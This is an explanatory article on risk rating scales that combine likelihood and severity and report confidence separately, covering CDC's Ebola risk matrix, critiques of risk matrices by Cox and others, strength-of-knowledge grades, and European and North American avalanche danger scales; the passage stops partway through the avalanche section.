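# Risk rating scales that combine likelihood and severity and report confidence separately

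## Likelihood, severity, level and confidence

A risk rating scale sorts possible harmful events into a few ranked levels, such as "low", "considerable" and "high". Many scales base the level on judgements of how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. Some also state confidence separately, to indicate how good the evidence behind the level is. Safety engineers, avalanche forecasters, astronomers, epidemiologists, climate scientists, intelligence analysts and developers of the most capable AI models all use scales of this general kind.

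A rating from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has all of these parts. In May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or drug. In *Assessment of Risk to the U.S. Population from the Ebola Disease Outbreak*, Richard, Routledge and colleagues (2026) rated the risk to the US population over the next three months. They judged the likelihood of infection extremely low and its impact high, combined these into an overall risk of "low", and reported moderate confidence in the result.

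A hospital planner or a traveller can learn from the word "low" how much concern the outbreak warrants. The rating combines likelihood and severity, so a disease that killed between 25% and 50% of known patients in its two earlier outbreaks can still be rated low because very few people in the United States are likely to catch it. "Moderate confidence" describes the evidence behind the rating. It is not a measure of the chance of catching Ebola, and it does not mean that "low" has an even chance of being right. Richard and colleagues had credible information from reliable sources and needed few assumptions, but the virus had caused only two earlier outbreaks, and limited testing in the affected region left the true size of the current one unclear.

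### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the Ebola rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The potential for a harmful event, described by its likelihood and severity, before asking who or what is exposed to it | Spread of Bundibugyo virus from the outbreak |
| Risk | Hazard combined with exposure and vulnerability: the chance and extent of harm to particular people or things | Harm to the general US population |
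| Likelihood | How probable the event is in a stated area or population and a stated period | Extremely low |
| Severity | How much harm the event would do if it happened | High (CDC's word is "impact") |
| Level | The single rating that results from merging likelihood and severity | Low |
| Confidence | A statement about how well founded the rating is, given the evidence behind it | Moderate |

Specialists in disaster reduction distinguish hazard from risk, although everyday speech treats them as the same thing. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure refers to the people, buildings and other assets in places where the hazard can strike, and vulnerability refers to the conditions that make them more susceptible to it. *Disaster risk*, from the UN Office for Disaster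 Risk Reduction (UNDRR), adds a fourth element, capacity, meaning the resources people have for coping. It defines risk as the potential loss in a specific period, determined by all four elements together.

A flood in an uninhabited valley is a hazard that poses almost no risk. If people build a town there, the risk rises but the hazard stays the same. If they put the houses on stilts, the risk falls again. Avalanche forecasters rate hazard in roughly this sense, before anyone goes onto the slope. CDC's level is a rating of risk because its two components already include exposure and vulnerability. The likelihood of infection depends on how many people are exposed to the virus and how susceptible they are, and the impact depends partly on immunity and the available treatments.

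CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA) combines likelihood and impact into one level using a grid called a risk matrix, which it describes in *How CFA Conducts Risk Assessments*. Likelihood and impact each have six steps, from extremely low to very high, and the matrix assigns a level to each of the 36 combinations. In the Ebola assessment, extremely low likelihood and high impact gave a level of "low". If the likelihood had been very low, the level would have been "moderate". Confidence is graded separately as low, moderate or high and is not part of the matrix.

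### Area, population and period

A likelihood has no definite meaning unless the rater states the place, people and period it covers. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, independent of other years. The chance of at least one flood is then about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. The chance also grows with area. In a region with a hundred such towns on unconnected rivers, the chance that at least one floods this year is again about 63%, although each town still faces 1%. A rater could therefore correctly call a flood "unlikely" for one town and "likely" for the region.

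In October 2026, after a laboratory technician died in the Irkutsk region of Siberia, possibly of pneumonic plague, a World Health Organization (WHO) spokesman put the risk at moderate to low for Irkutsk, low for Russia and very low for the WHO's European region (The Straits Times, *WHO says ‘low’ risk in Russia following plague reports*). The three ratings for this one suspected case are consistent because each covers a different area.

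Risk can differ just as much between populations within a single area. In the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation's *Measles Scenario-Based Human Health Risk Assessment* (2025), Johns Hopkins University researchers rated the risk from the US measles outbreak separately for the general public, unvaccinated people, children and healthcare workers living in or travelling to outbreak areas. They rated it "high" for two groups and "low-moderate" for the other two.

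For this reason CDC has its assessors consider who is at risk, from what, over what period and where the event is occurring before they rate anything. They also need to specify which event they are rating. Richard and colleagues rated the likelihood of infected travellers spreading the disease to the United States "very low" and the likelihood of infection in the US population "extremely low". The virus could arrive without infecting many people, since one sick traveller is enough to bring it into the country. CDC's definition of an extremely low likelihood of infection includes an expected prevalence far below 1% of the population. A handful of imported cases would easily fit that description, because 1% of the country's some 340 million people is 3.4 million.

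A precise number can also mislead if readers aren't told what it is relative to. The modelling behind the Ebola rating put the relative risk of importation to the United States at 1.3%. That figure compares the United States with other possible destinations. It is not the chance that a case arrives within three months, which also depends on how many infected travellers are likely to leave the outbreak area.

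Ratings also expire. The three months covered by the June assessment ended in early September. CDC's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026), in its October 22 version, again rates the risk to the American public as low, but this rating applies to a later period, and by then the outbreak had become the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record.

### Why levels cannot be added or averaged

The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks "moderate" as worse than "low" but does not define how much worse. In CDC's definitions, "extremely low" likelihood has a rough numerical ceiling and "very low" has none, so a reader cannot measure the gap between the two.

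Numbering the levels of a scale makes the gaps between them look equal. On a four-level scale, for example, a typical hazard might have an expected loss of $1,000 a year at level 1, $10,000 at level 2, $100,000 at level 3 and $1 million at level 4. (Expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the size of the loss.) Factory A has one hazard at level 1 and one at level 4, and factory B has two at level 3. B looks worse on both the average level (3, compared with 2.5 for A) and the total (6, compared with 5), but its expected loss is $200,000 a year, compared with $1,001,000 for A.

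Averaging levels is unreliable because their numeric labels are arbitrary. If the designers of the scale had called the top level 10 instead of 4, every hazard would keep its rank, but A's average would rise from 2.5 to 5.5 and exceed B's. The comparison of averages therefore depends on the choice of labels rather than on the hazards. An assessor can still compare two levels, count how often each one occurs, or report the highest.

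Two finished CDC ratings have no meaningful average, even though averaging reproduces the levels in CDC's grid. If the steps on each scale are numbered from 1 to 6, the level in each of the 36 cells equals the average of the likelihood and impact steps, with halves rounded up. The Ebola rating, for example, combines steps 1 and 5 to give 3, "low". This formula summarizes the levels CDC assigned, and another agency could assign them differently. It gives no reason to believe that the step from "very low" to "low" represents as large an increase in risk as the step from "moderate" to "high".

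### Equal probability, unequal confidence

Two hazards can have the same estimated probability even when there is much less evidence for one estimate than for the other. Suppose the best estimate for each is a 1% chance of the event per trial, where a trial might be a rocket launch, a winter or a month of running a machine.

Statisticians often describe an uncertain probability with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Its curve covers every possible value of the probability, from 0 to 100%, and is higher where a value is more plausible. The two numbers work like a tally, with *a* standing for trials in which the event happened and *b* for trials in which it did not. The estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After each new trial, the analyst adds 1 to *a* if the event happened and 1 to *b* if it did not.

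Suppose the probability of one hazard has a Beta(10, 990) distribution, equivalent to 10 events in 1,000 trials, and the probability of another has a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, equivalent to 0.1 events in 10 trials. Both give an estimate of 1%, but the second represents a weak initial guess rather than observed events, and new data will quickly outweigh it.

| | Beta(10, 990) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
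|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10/1,000 = 1% | 0.1/10 = 1% |
| After one further trial, with an event | 11/1,001 ≈ 1.1% | 1.1/11 = 10% |
| After one further trial, without an event | 10/1,001 ≈ 0.999% | 0.1/11 ≈ 0.91% |
| After 100 further trials, all without an event | 10/1,100 ≈ 0.91% | 0.1/110 ≈ 0.09% |

A single event barely moves the first estimate but multiplies the second by ten. The estimates differ in resilience, which is how little a probability estimate would move if new evidence arrived. Nearly all of the first curve lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The second curve has more than half its weight on probabilities below one in ten thousand and a little over 2% of its weight on probabilities above one in ten. An analyst who holds the second estimate believes, in effect, that the hazard is probably negligible, with a small chance of being serious, and 1% is the average of those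 beliefs.

For a decision about only the next trial, with the same loss at stake, the two hazards have the same expected loss. They differ when a decision covers more than one trial. The chance of an event in both of the next two trials is about 0.011% for the first hazard (1% times 1.1%) and 0.1% for the second (1% times 10%), roughly nine times as much. The value of further research also differs, because a few more trials could completely change the estimate for the second hazard but would barely change the estimate for the first.

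The last row of the table shows that a long run without events lowers the second estimate much more than the first, so low confidence does not mean that the true probability is higher than the estimate.

Some agencies grade confidence in a way that comes close to resilience. The British government's *Appendix B. Assessing the quality of evidence and confidence in the risk* (2023) defines evidence as good if further research is unlikely to change assessors' confidence in it, and unsatisfactory if further research is very likely to do so and likely to change the assessment. Confidence in the rating then follows the grade that most of the evidence received. CDC instead considers the quality and amount of existing evidence and how well different lines of it agree. The tally in a Beta distribution captures the amount fairly well, but not the possibility that past trials were unlike the next one,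 which an assessor would also have to weigh. Scholars of intelligence analysis dispute whether confidence can be separated from probability at all, but the arithmetic at least shows that two estimates can give the same probability and differ in how much new evidence would change them.

### What a scale can do with uncertainty

The designers of a scale have three options. The first is to report uncertainty beside the level, as CDC did in June when it gave a rating of "low" with moderate confidence. On such a scale, the two Beta hazards would share a level if they had the same severity, but their confidence grades would differ. The reader has to decide what to do with a low rating that is based on little evidence.

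They can also include the uncertainty in the level, usually by rounding up when in doubt. If Richard and colleagues had raised the likelihood by one step to account for what they did not know about the outbreak, the level on CDC's grid would have been "moderate" instead of "low". The second Beta hazard would likewise be rated above the first, even though the estimates are equal. Assessors round up as a precaution, because underrating a danger may do more harm than overrating it. Readers then have one word to act on, but they cannot tell from it whether the event is more probable or the evidence is weaker.

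Or they can leave uncertainty out, which gives the two Beta hazards identical ratings. An agency may do this in one publication and not in another. For example, the key points at the top of CDC's October page give only the level, while the June assessment also gives the confidence grade. The scales for avalanches, asteroids, disease outbreaks, climate change, intelligence judgements and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) differ in which of these options they use.

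## What a risk matrix loses by merging two measures

CDC's grid is a large example of a risk matrix, a tool that engineers and safety managers use every day and that European avalanche forecasters and AI developers also use. The most common size in the oil and gas industry is five rows by five columns, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best* (2014), which summarizes a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices as the "weapon of choice" when they have few data.

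### Three merging rules

Designers call the steps on each axis bands, number them from 1 upward, and usually colour the levels green, yellow or red. A band can be a word, such as "remote" or "catastrophic", or a range of numbers. In one example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a likelihood band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year on one site.

Some designers multiply the likelihood and severity band numbers. A guest article published by Wolters Kluwer criticizes safety guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority for using this rule. It argues that multiplying makes a "remote" and "hazardous" event look exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, although band numbers are only ranks.

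Others add the band numbers, as the International Maritime Organization does in its guidelines for ship safety. A third group fills in the table by hand. The British defence standard Def Stan 00-56 once gave an example with six likelihoods, four severities and four classes from A (worst) to D. Its cells still follow an addition rule. If both sets of bands are numbered upward from 1, a sum of 8 or more is class A, 7 is B, 5 or 6 is C, and anything lower is D. A designer could break that pattern, for instance to put every catastrophic outcome in class A or B, however unlikely.

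Adding the likelihood and severity band numbers makes sense when each band covers values ten times larger than the band below, because the logarithms of likelihood and severity add up to the logarithm of expected loss. Multiplying the band numbers can then rank rare catastrophes too low. Suppose one hazard is in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5, and another is in likelihood band 2 and severity band 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the rare catastrophe ranks lower. The sums are 6 and 5, which is the right order for typical hazards in those cells, because the catastrophe's expected loss is about ten times larger.

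### Rank reversal

Once likelihood and severity are sorted into bands, no merging rule can recover the differences within each band. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 in five equal bands, and the score is the product of the two band numbers.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Bands | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.152 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.086 |

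B gets the higher score although A's expected loss is almost 80% larger. A is near the top of both its bands, while B is just above the bottom of both its bands. Expected losses run from 0.04 to 0.16 in A's cell and from 0.08 to 0.24 in B's, so the two ranges overlap. Adding the band numbers gives A a 4 and B a 5, which is the same wrong order. A manager relying on these scores, with money to eliminate only one hazard, would choose B and remove the smaller expected loss.

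The order also depends on where the designer set the boundaries between bands. If the boundary between bands 2 and 3 moved from 0.40 to 0.38 on both axes, A would score 9 and B would stay at 6.

Wider bands hide larger differences. With tenfold bands, one cell might cover hazards with a yearly likelihood between 0.1% and 1% and a loss between $100,000 and $1 million. A 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $100 a year. A 0.99% chance of losing $990,000 has an expected loss of about $9,800 a year. That is 98 times as much, but the matrix gives both hazards the same level. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts this hundredfold spread as a limitation of a coarse tool, and warns readers not to use a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical safety target.

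An open-ended top band has no limit on its spread. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel give an example in which every loss above $20 million counts as "catastrophic", so a loss of just over $20 million shares a band with one of $50 billion, roughly what the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout cost BP.

### Cox's conditions

The most cited critique comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Cox asked what a matrix must look like if its colours are to agree, at least roughly, with expected loss. The blog Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions, which apply to a matrix with both axes running from 0 to 1:

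- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in likelihood and severity cannot take a hazard straight from green to red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one has to cross a cell of another colour.
- Consistent colouring: cells that cover equal expected losses should have equal colours. Rectangular cells make this impossible in full, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

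These requirements determine most of the colouring, though they seem modest. In particular, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Hazards with equal expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downward, because higher severity must be offset by lower likelihood. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, one of these curves would cross it. Some points in the green cell would then lie above the curve and some in the red cell below it, which would break weak consistency.

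Red cannot appear in the bottom row or the left-hand column either, because those cells reach down to zero likelihood or zero severity. Some hazards in them therefore have almost no expected loss, less than some hazards in the green corner. Together with the other two conditions, this makes the whole bottom row and left-hand column green and keeps red out of the next row and column. With three colours, only one pattern remains for a three-by-three matrix, with a single red cell in the top right corner, and only one for a four-by-four, with a block of four red cells in that corner. Neither adding nor multiplying band numbers can produce the four-by-four pattern.

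Even a matrix that obeys all three conditions misranks some hazards, because the conditions guarantee only that red hazards are worse than green ones. On the four-by-four matrix, a 24% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, with an expected loss of 0.24, while a hazard at 0.26 on both axes is yellow, though its expected loss is only 0.068. This matters for rare disasters, because equal bands put every likelihood below 25% in the same row and the conditions force that row to be green.

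Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. This is a demanding standard, because it counts only the pairs for which the levels guarantee the right order. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has one low, two medium and one high cell, with hazards spread evenly over it. Only pairs of one low and one high hazard are certain to be in the right order, and they make up one pair in eight. But a medium hazard has a larger expected loss than a low one about 83% of the time, so the matrix still orders those pairs much better than guessing would.

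That advantage depends on how the hazards are spread. Suppose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse events are rarer, and take the extreme case where the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard at (0.375, 0.375) is in the low cell with an expected loss of 0.141, while one at (0.10, 0.65) is in a medium cell with an expected loss of 0.065. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller expected loss than every low one. The matrix therefore ranks all such pairs wrongly, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this.

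Real hazards often have this negative correlation, partly because safety measures make the worst accidents rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that donated blood can carry. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. The low level covered a thousandfold range of calculated risk, as Cox's argument would suggest, but the matrix put none of the twelve infections in the wrong order. Reversals appeared only after they added four invented infections, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated "medium" with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a calculated risk of at least 3 was rated "low".

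The study is small, and its risk figures depend on severity scores that the researchers set themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. Still, it suggests that the worst case in Cox's paper is a possibility to check for rather than the normal result. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that health agencies should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions.

### Tests on published matrices

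Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a library of petroleum engineering papers and kept 30 that recommended risk matrices and showed one in use. In most of these papers, the matrix was coloured inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

Five of the 30 numbered their bands downward, so that 1 was the worst, and the others numbered them upward. This arbitrary choice can reverse the ranking of two hazards when the score is a product, but not when it is a sum. With upward numbering, a rare catastrophe in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5 scores 5, so it ranks as less serious than a hazard in bands 2 and 3, which scores 6. With the numbering reversed, the catastrophe still scores 5 but the other hazard scores 12. Low scores are now worse, so the catastrophe ranks as more serious.

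The three also varied the width of the bands, using a single multiplier to set all the bands between the first and the last, and ranked the same outcomes again each time. In most of their set-ups the ranking changed with the multiplier, and small changes in the multiplier could alter the ranking greatly. They point out that there is no established method for choosing the bands, and that many engineers copy the ones in their company's manual.

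### The case for keeping the matrix

When Bratvold presented this work in 2013, practitioners in the audience said that matrices were good communication tools whatever their flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he replied that a matrix leads people into the wrong conversation. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices much as the audience did. In his experience, they keep a workshop on track and direct managers to the largest risks, and the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating.

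This defence treats the matrix as a screening tool. A team choosing which five of fifty hazards to study in detail can tolerate a few reversals among the middle ranks, but a company that refuses to spend money on anything below red cannot. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix for initial screening and advises against relying on it alone for complex or high-consequence issues. It also warns that experts who know where the boundaries lie may adjust their estimates to keep a hazard out of a level that attracts management's attention.

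Better design removes some of the errors. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, summarize 2015 advice from the Danish safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm, who recommended logarithmic axes and colours that never move towards green as likelihood or severity rises. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, had also argued for logarithmic axes, because they separate hazards of very different sizes. Logarithmic axes also remove the reason for a green bottom row, provided that the lowest band starts at a positive value instead of zero. If the designer adds the band numbers, a hazard can have up to ten times the expected loss of one that scores one point higher, but never more than the expected loss of one that scores two points higher.

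Splitting each tenfold band in two reduces the spread of risk inside a cell from a hundredfold to tenfold, but a five-by-five matrix becomes ten-by-ten and assessors have to distinguish likelihoods that differ by a factor of about three. Duijm preferred to drop the bands and plot each hazard at its estimated values on a continuous diagram. This eliminates the reversals caused by banding, but only for hazards whose likelihood and severity someone can quantify.

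There is little evidence about how people use risk matrices. Cox in 2008, and Thomas and his colleagues some years later, found almost no research on whether matrices improve decisions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered questions about imaginary flood risks. In the first experiment, people compared risks about as well with a standard matrix as with a short paragraph of text, scoring 7.6 and 7.2 out of 18, a difference that chance could explain. They did slightly better with a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the top right than with the text.

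The labels on the axes mattered more than the shape. In the second experiment, each band stood for values five times larger than the one before. Participants who saw the bands labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.4 on average, and those who saw 1 to 5 scored 7.6, although the researchers had told both groups about the fivefold steps. So numbering bands from 1 to 5, the normal practice, hides how far apart the levels are. Participants also leaned slightly toward reducing a flood's impact rather than its likelihood, and no design changed that. Sutherland and colleagues measured whether people could read and compare one or two risks at a time. They did not test whether companies that use a matrix have fewer accidents.

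### One hazard, many outcomes

Most hazards have several possible outcomes, each with its own likelihood and severity, but the discussion so far assumes only one. A factory fire may scorch a wall or destroy the site. In this example, a factory has at most one fire a year and is rated on a matrix where each band covers a tenfold range. Likelihood band 5 starts at 10% a year, and severity band 1 starts at $10,000. The risk level is the sum of the two band numbers, where 6 or 7 is "moderate", 8 or 9 is "high" and 10 is "very high".

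| Outcome plotted | Likelihood per year | Loss | Bands | Level | Likelihood × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire (most likely) | 20% | $30,000 | 5 + 1 | Moderate | $6,000 |
| Serious fire | 2% | $3 million | 4 + 3 | Moderate | $60,000 |
| Destruction of the site (worst credible) | 0.2% | $300 million | 3 + 5 | High | $600,000 |
| Any fire, at its average loss (expected) | 22.2% | $3 million | 5 + 3 | High | $666,000 |

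Assessors can rate the same factory's fire hazard differently depending on which outcome they plot. One who plots the most likely outcome rates the hazard moderate and leaves out 99% of the expected loss, while one who plots the worst credible outcome rates it high. A careless assessor might combine the worst loss with the likelihood of any fire at all, which gives a sum of 10, "very high", and overstates the expected loss a hundredfold. As Cox argues, nobody can classify severity objectively while the consequences are uncertain. This is one reason two competent people can disagree about a level.

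Plotting the worst credible outcome works well in this example because that outcome accounts for most of the expected loss, but it works badly for a hazard whose harm comes mainly from frequent small accidents. Assessors need to know which outcome to plot before they start. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, plots a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for every risk.

The rating also depends on how the assessor defines the event. If the assessor splits the destruction of the site into ten causes, such as arson or faulty wiring, each with a likelihood of 0.02%, each drops to "moderate", although the factory is no safer. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting", and a matrix cannot correct for it because it rates issues one at a time.

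Engineers can avoid choosing one outcome by drawing a frequency-severity curve, which shows, for each size of loss, how likely a loss at least that large is. For the factory, the curve passes through 22.2% at $30,000, 2.2% at $3 million and 0.2% at $300 million. On linear axes, the area under it is the expected loss of $666,000 a year. When the harm is deaths, engineers call this an FN-curve, for the frequency *F* of accidents with *N* or more deaths. Two hazards can have curves with equal areas under them but very different shapes. A regulator who cares more about one accident with a hundred deaths than a hundred accidents with one death each can see this difference on the curves, but not from a risk level.

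The curve may be uncertain. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 that analysts draw a family of curves, each labelled with their confidence that the true curve lies below it. Duijm suggested a simpler version for diagrams, in which a box around each point shows the range of plausible values. Both methods work only if the analyst can put numbers on the uncertainty.

### Strength of knowledge

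When nobody can quantify the uncertainty in a risk estimate, a verbal grade is an alternative. The Norwegian risk researchers Flage and Aven proposed one in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (2009), and analysts have since added it to matrices and similar diagrams. Flage and Aven treat a probability as an expression of what an assessor believes given some background knowledge, which may be poor. The assessor therefore examines how well people understand the phenomena and can model them, how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data exists, and whether experts agree.

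Uncertainty is "minor" only if all four are good. It is "significant" if any one is bad, for example if data are missing or the assumptions are strong simplifications. Anything in between is "moderate". Later writers reverse the scale and rate knowledge as strong, moderate or weak.

Flage and Aven discuss the risk of a gas explosion on an offshore oil platform. Applying their criteria to the details they give produces this rating:

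| Criterion | Offshore gas explosion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | A very crude model of how leaking gas spreads, in which the analyst has little confidence | Bad |
| Assumptions | An average number of workers near the leak, although the real number varies widely | Doubtful |
| Data | Two sources that give markedly different numbers of leaks per year | Bad |
| Expert agreement | Not described | Open |

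One bad verdict would be enough to make the uncertainty significant and the knowledge weak, so both ratings apply here. If the explosion were rated "moderate" on the platform's matrix, the full rating would be "moderate, weak knowledge". The knowledge rating does not change the level, just as CDC's confidence grade does not change CDC's level.

An assessor also needs to ask whether the uncertainty affects the conclusion. Flage and Aven grade sensitivity by how much an input would have to change to alter the conclusion. Calculated risk on the platform rises roughly in proportion to the number of leaks, so uncertainty about that number has a significant effect. The same uncertainty about an input that barely affects the result would need little attention.

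Aven (2010) uses the example of divers who worked on offshore petroleum projects in the 1970s to show how a probability reported alone can hide weak knowledge. An analyst at the time might have put the chance that a diver would develop health problems over the next thirty years at 1%, since there was no strong evidence of harm. Many divers later became seriously ill. With a warning that the estimate rested on weak knowledge, the companies could have seen that 1% reflected a lack of evidence more than evidence of safety. However, one case picked in hindsight cannot show that weakly supported estimates are usually too low, and there may be as many forgotten cases in which the estimate was too high.

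Readers could use the grade as a second test of whether a risk is acceptable. *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* (Aven, 2019) treats a risk as acceptable only if its probability is small enough and the knowledge behind that probability is strong enough. A "low" rating based on weak knowledge would then call for more research or extra protection. The grade describes the evidence, not the assessors' competence. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a careful assessment of a poorly understood hazard deserves a grade of "weak" but may still be better work than a careless assessment with plenty of data.

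The criteria leave room for disagreement, and Goerlandt and Reniers found that later papers had altered their wording. A hazard might have excellent data, sound models and reasonable assumptions, while experts still disagree about it. Under the original rule its uncertainty is high, because one bad criterion is enough. A 2012 version requires only one good criterion for low uncertainty and one bad one for high, so the hazard qualifies as both. A 2015 version requires all four criteria to be good for low and all four to be bad for high, so the hazard is rated medium. An agency that publishes a knowledge grade therefore also has to publish the rule it used.

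Risk analysts seem to like seeing a probability together with the strength of the knowledge behind it. In *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, Thekdi and Aven (2025) asked analysts to compare several ways of stating a risk, and Wilson and colleagues cite the survey in support of this format. But the survey measured specialists' preferences and did not test whether managers who see "moderate, weak knowledge" make better decisions than managers who see only "moderate".

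## How avalanche danger levels are set

Avalanche services publish a danger level from 1 to 5 for each mountain region. European forecasters look the level up in a matrix much like the ones engineers use. North American forecasters share a standard method for judging how likely and how large avalanches will be, but it doesn't include a step for setting the danger level. Some Canadian forecasters also record how confident they are.

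Forecasters cannot measure avalanche danger directly, so they infer what the snow is like across a whole region from snow tests at a few points, reports of recent avalanches, computer models and a weather forecast.

### The European and North American scales

Before 1993, France, Italy, Switzerland, Germany and Austria each had their own danger scale, with six to eight levels. In 1993 the European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), the association in which national and regional services agree on standards, introduced a common scale with five levels: low, moderate, considerable, high and very high. *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool to determine the regional avalanche danger level* (Müller, Techel and Mitterer, 2025) traces most of the scale's wording to a Swiss scale of 1985 and says that it has barely changed since. North American services adopted the European scale with small adjustments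 in 1994. US and Canadian specialists began rewriting it in 2008, and in 2010 Grant Statham and colleagues presented the North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale, which also has five levels but calls the highest "extreme".

Most forecasts fall in the middle of the scale. According to EAWS's *Avalanche Danger Scale*, forecasters at avalanche.report, the joint service of Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino, issue level 2 on almost half of winter days and level 3 on about a third. About half of fatal accidents happen at level 3. The table compares how the two scales describe levels 2 and 3. The North American wording comes from Parks Canada's *North American public avalanche danger scale* and a fuller copy published by iNFOnews.ca.

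| | 2, moderate | 3, considerable |
|---|---|---|
| Europe: snowpack | "only moderately well bonded on some steep slopes" | "moderately to poorly bonded on many steep slopes" |
| Europe: triggering | Possible mainly under a high load, such as explosives or several skiers close together | Possible even under a low load, such as one skier riding gently |
| Europe: natural avalanches | Very large ones unlikely | Some large ones possible in certain situations, very large ones in isolated cases |
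| North America: likelihood | Natural avalanches unlikely, human-triggered ones possible | Natural avalanches possible, human-triggered ones likely |
| North America: size and spread | Small in specific areas, or large in isolated areas | Small in many areas, large in specific areas, or very large in isolated areas |

Between level 2 and level 3 of the European danger scale, the description changes from "some" weak slopes to "many", and the snow is also less well bonded. Neither description fits when a forecaster expects poorly bonded snow on only some steep slopes. The scale also doesn't define words such as "some", "possible" and "likely", and Müller and colleagues suspect that individual services have developed their own interpretations over the years.

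EAWS warns readers not to add the levels, a caution that applies to any ordinal scale. It also suggests that danger is "probably twice as high" at level 3 as at level 2, but cites no measurement to support this.

### The Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard

The North American committee soon decided that forecasters needed a common way to assess the hazard before anyone could define the levels. Tremper, a committee member and former director of the Utah Avalanche Center, describes this decision in *Applications of Risk Matrices for Avalanche Forecasting and Education* (2018). Statham, Haegeli and colleagues published the resulting method, the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard, in *Natural Hazards* in 2018. It is now standard in North America.

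A forecaster who follows the model answers four questions in order:

1. What type of avalanche problem is there?
2. Where in the terrain is it?
3. How likely is an avalanche?
4. How big will it be?

An avalanche problem is a typical scenario, such as a wind slab (a cohesive layer of wind-blown snow) or a persistent slab (a layer of snow on a weak layer that stays weak for a long time). The forecaster answers the questions separately for each problem.

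The likelihood in the third question comes from two judgements. Sensitivity to triggers is how easily the snow releases. On "touchy" snow a person is almost certain to trigger an avalanche, on "reactive" snow a person can do so easily, "stubborn" snow usually takes explosives, and "unreactive" snow does not release at all. Spatial distribution is how common the problem is in the terrain. An "isolated" problem exists in only a few places, a "specific" one in places with something in common, such as gullies, and a "widespread" one in many places. The forecaster then reads the likelihood from a table:

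| | Isolated | Specific | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreactive | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Stubborn | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Reactive | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
| Touchy | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |

Avalanche size describes destructive potential on a scale from 1 to 5. In the European definitions, a size 1 avalanche is unlikely to bury a person, size 2 can kill a person, size 3 can destroy cars and small buildings, size 4 can destroy trains, and size 5 can devastate the landscape.

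Finally, the forecaster draws each problem as a rectangle on a chart, with likelihood on the vertical axis and size on the horizontal. The rectangle's height shows the range of likelihoods, and its width shows the range of sizes. In one example that Müller and colleagues adapt from the 2018 paper, persistent slab avalanches are "possible" and could range from size 2 to size 4, so their rectangle is wide. Storm slabs are "likely" to "almost certain" and mostly around size 2, so their rectangle is narrower.

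This is similar to the box that Duijm suggested for risk diagrams, but Tremper describes the rectangle's size and shape as showing "uncertainty or variability". A wide rectangle may mean that the forecaster doesn't know how large the persistent slabs will be, or that the forecaster knows some slopes will produce size 2 avalanches and others size 4. More field observations could narrow the rectangle in the first case but not in the second.

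Statham and colleagues deliberately ended the model at the chart and did not have it assign a danger level. They designed it for every kind of avalanche operation, from guiding to road safety, and at any scale. A road crew can use the chart to decide whether to close a road and doesn't need a public rating. The disadvantage is that two forecasters could draw identical charts and publish different danger levels without breaking the model's rules.

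### Putting numbers on the words

The 2018 model does not define "likely" as a percentage. Its creators argued that the word has to cover very different probabilities at different scales, since a probability of 0.01 could count as likely on a single slope while 0.1 could count as unlikely across an entire region.

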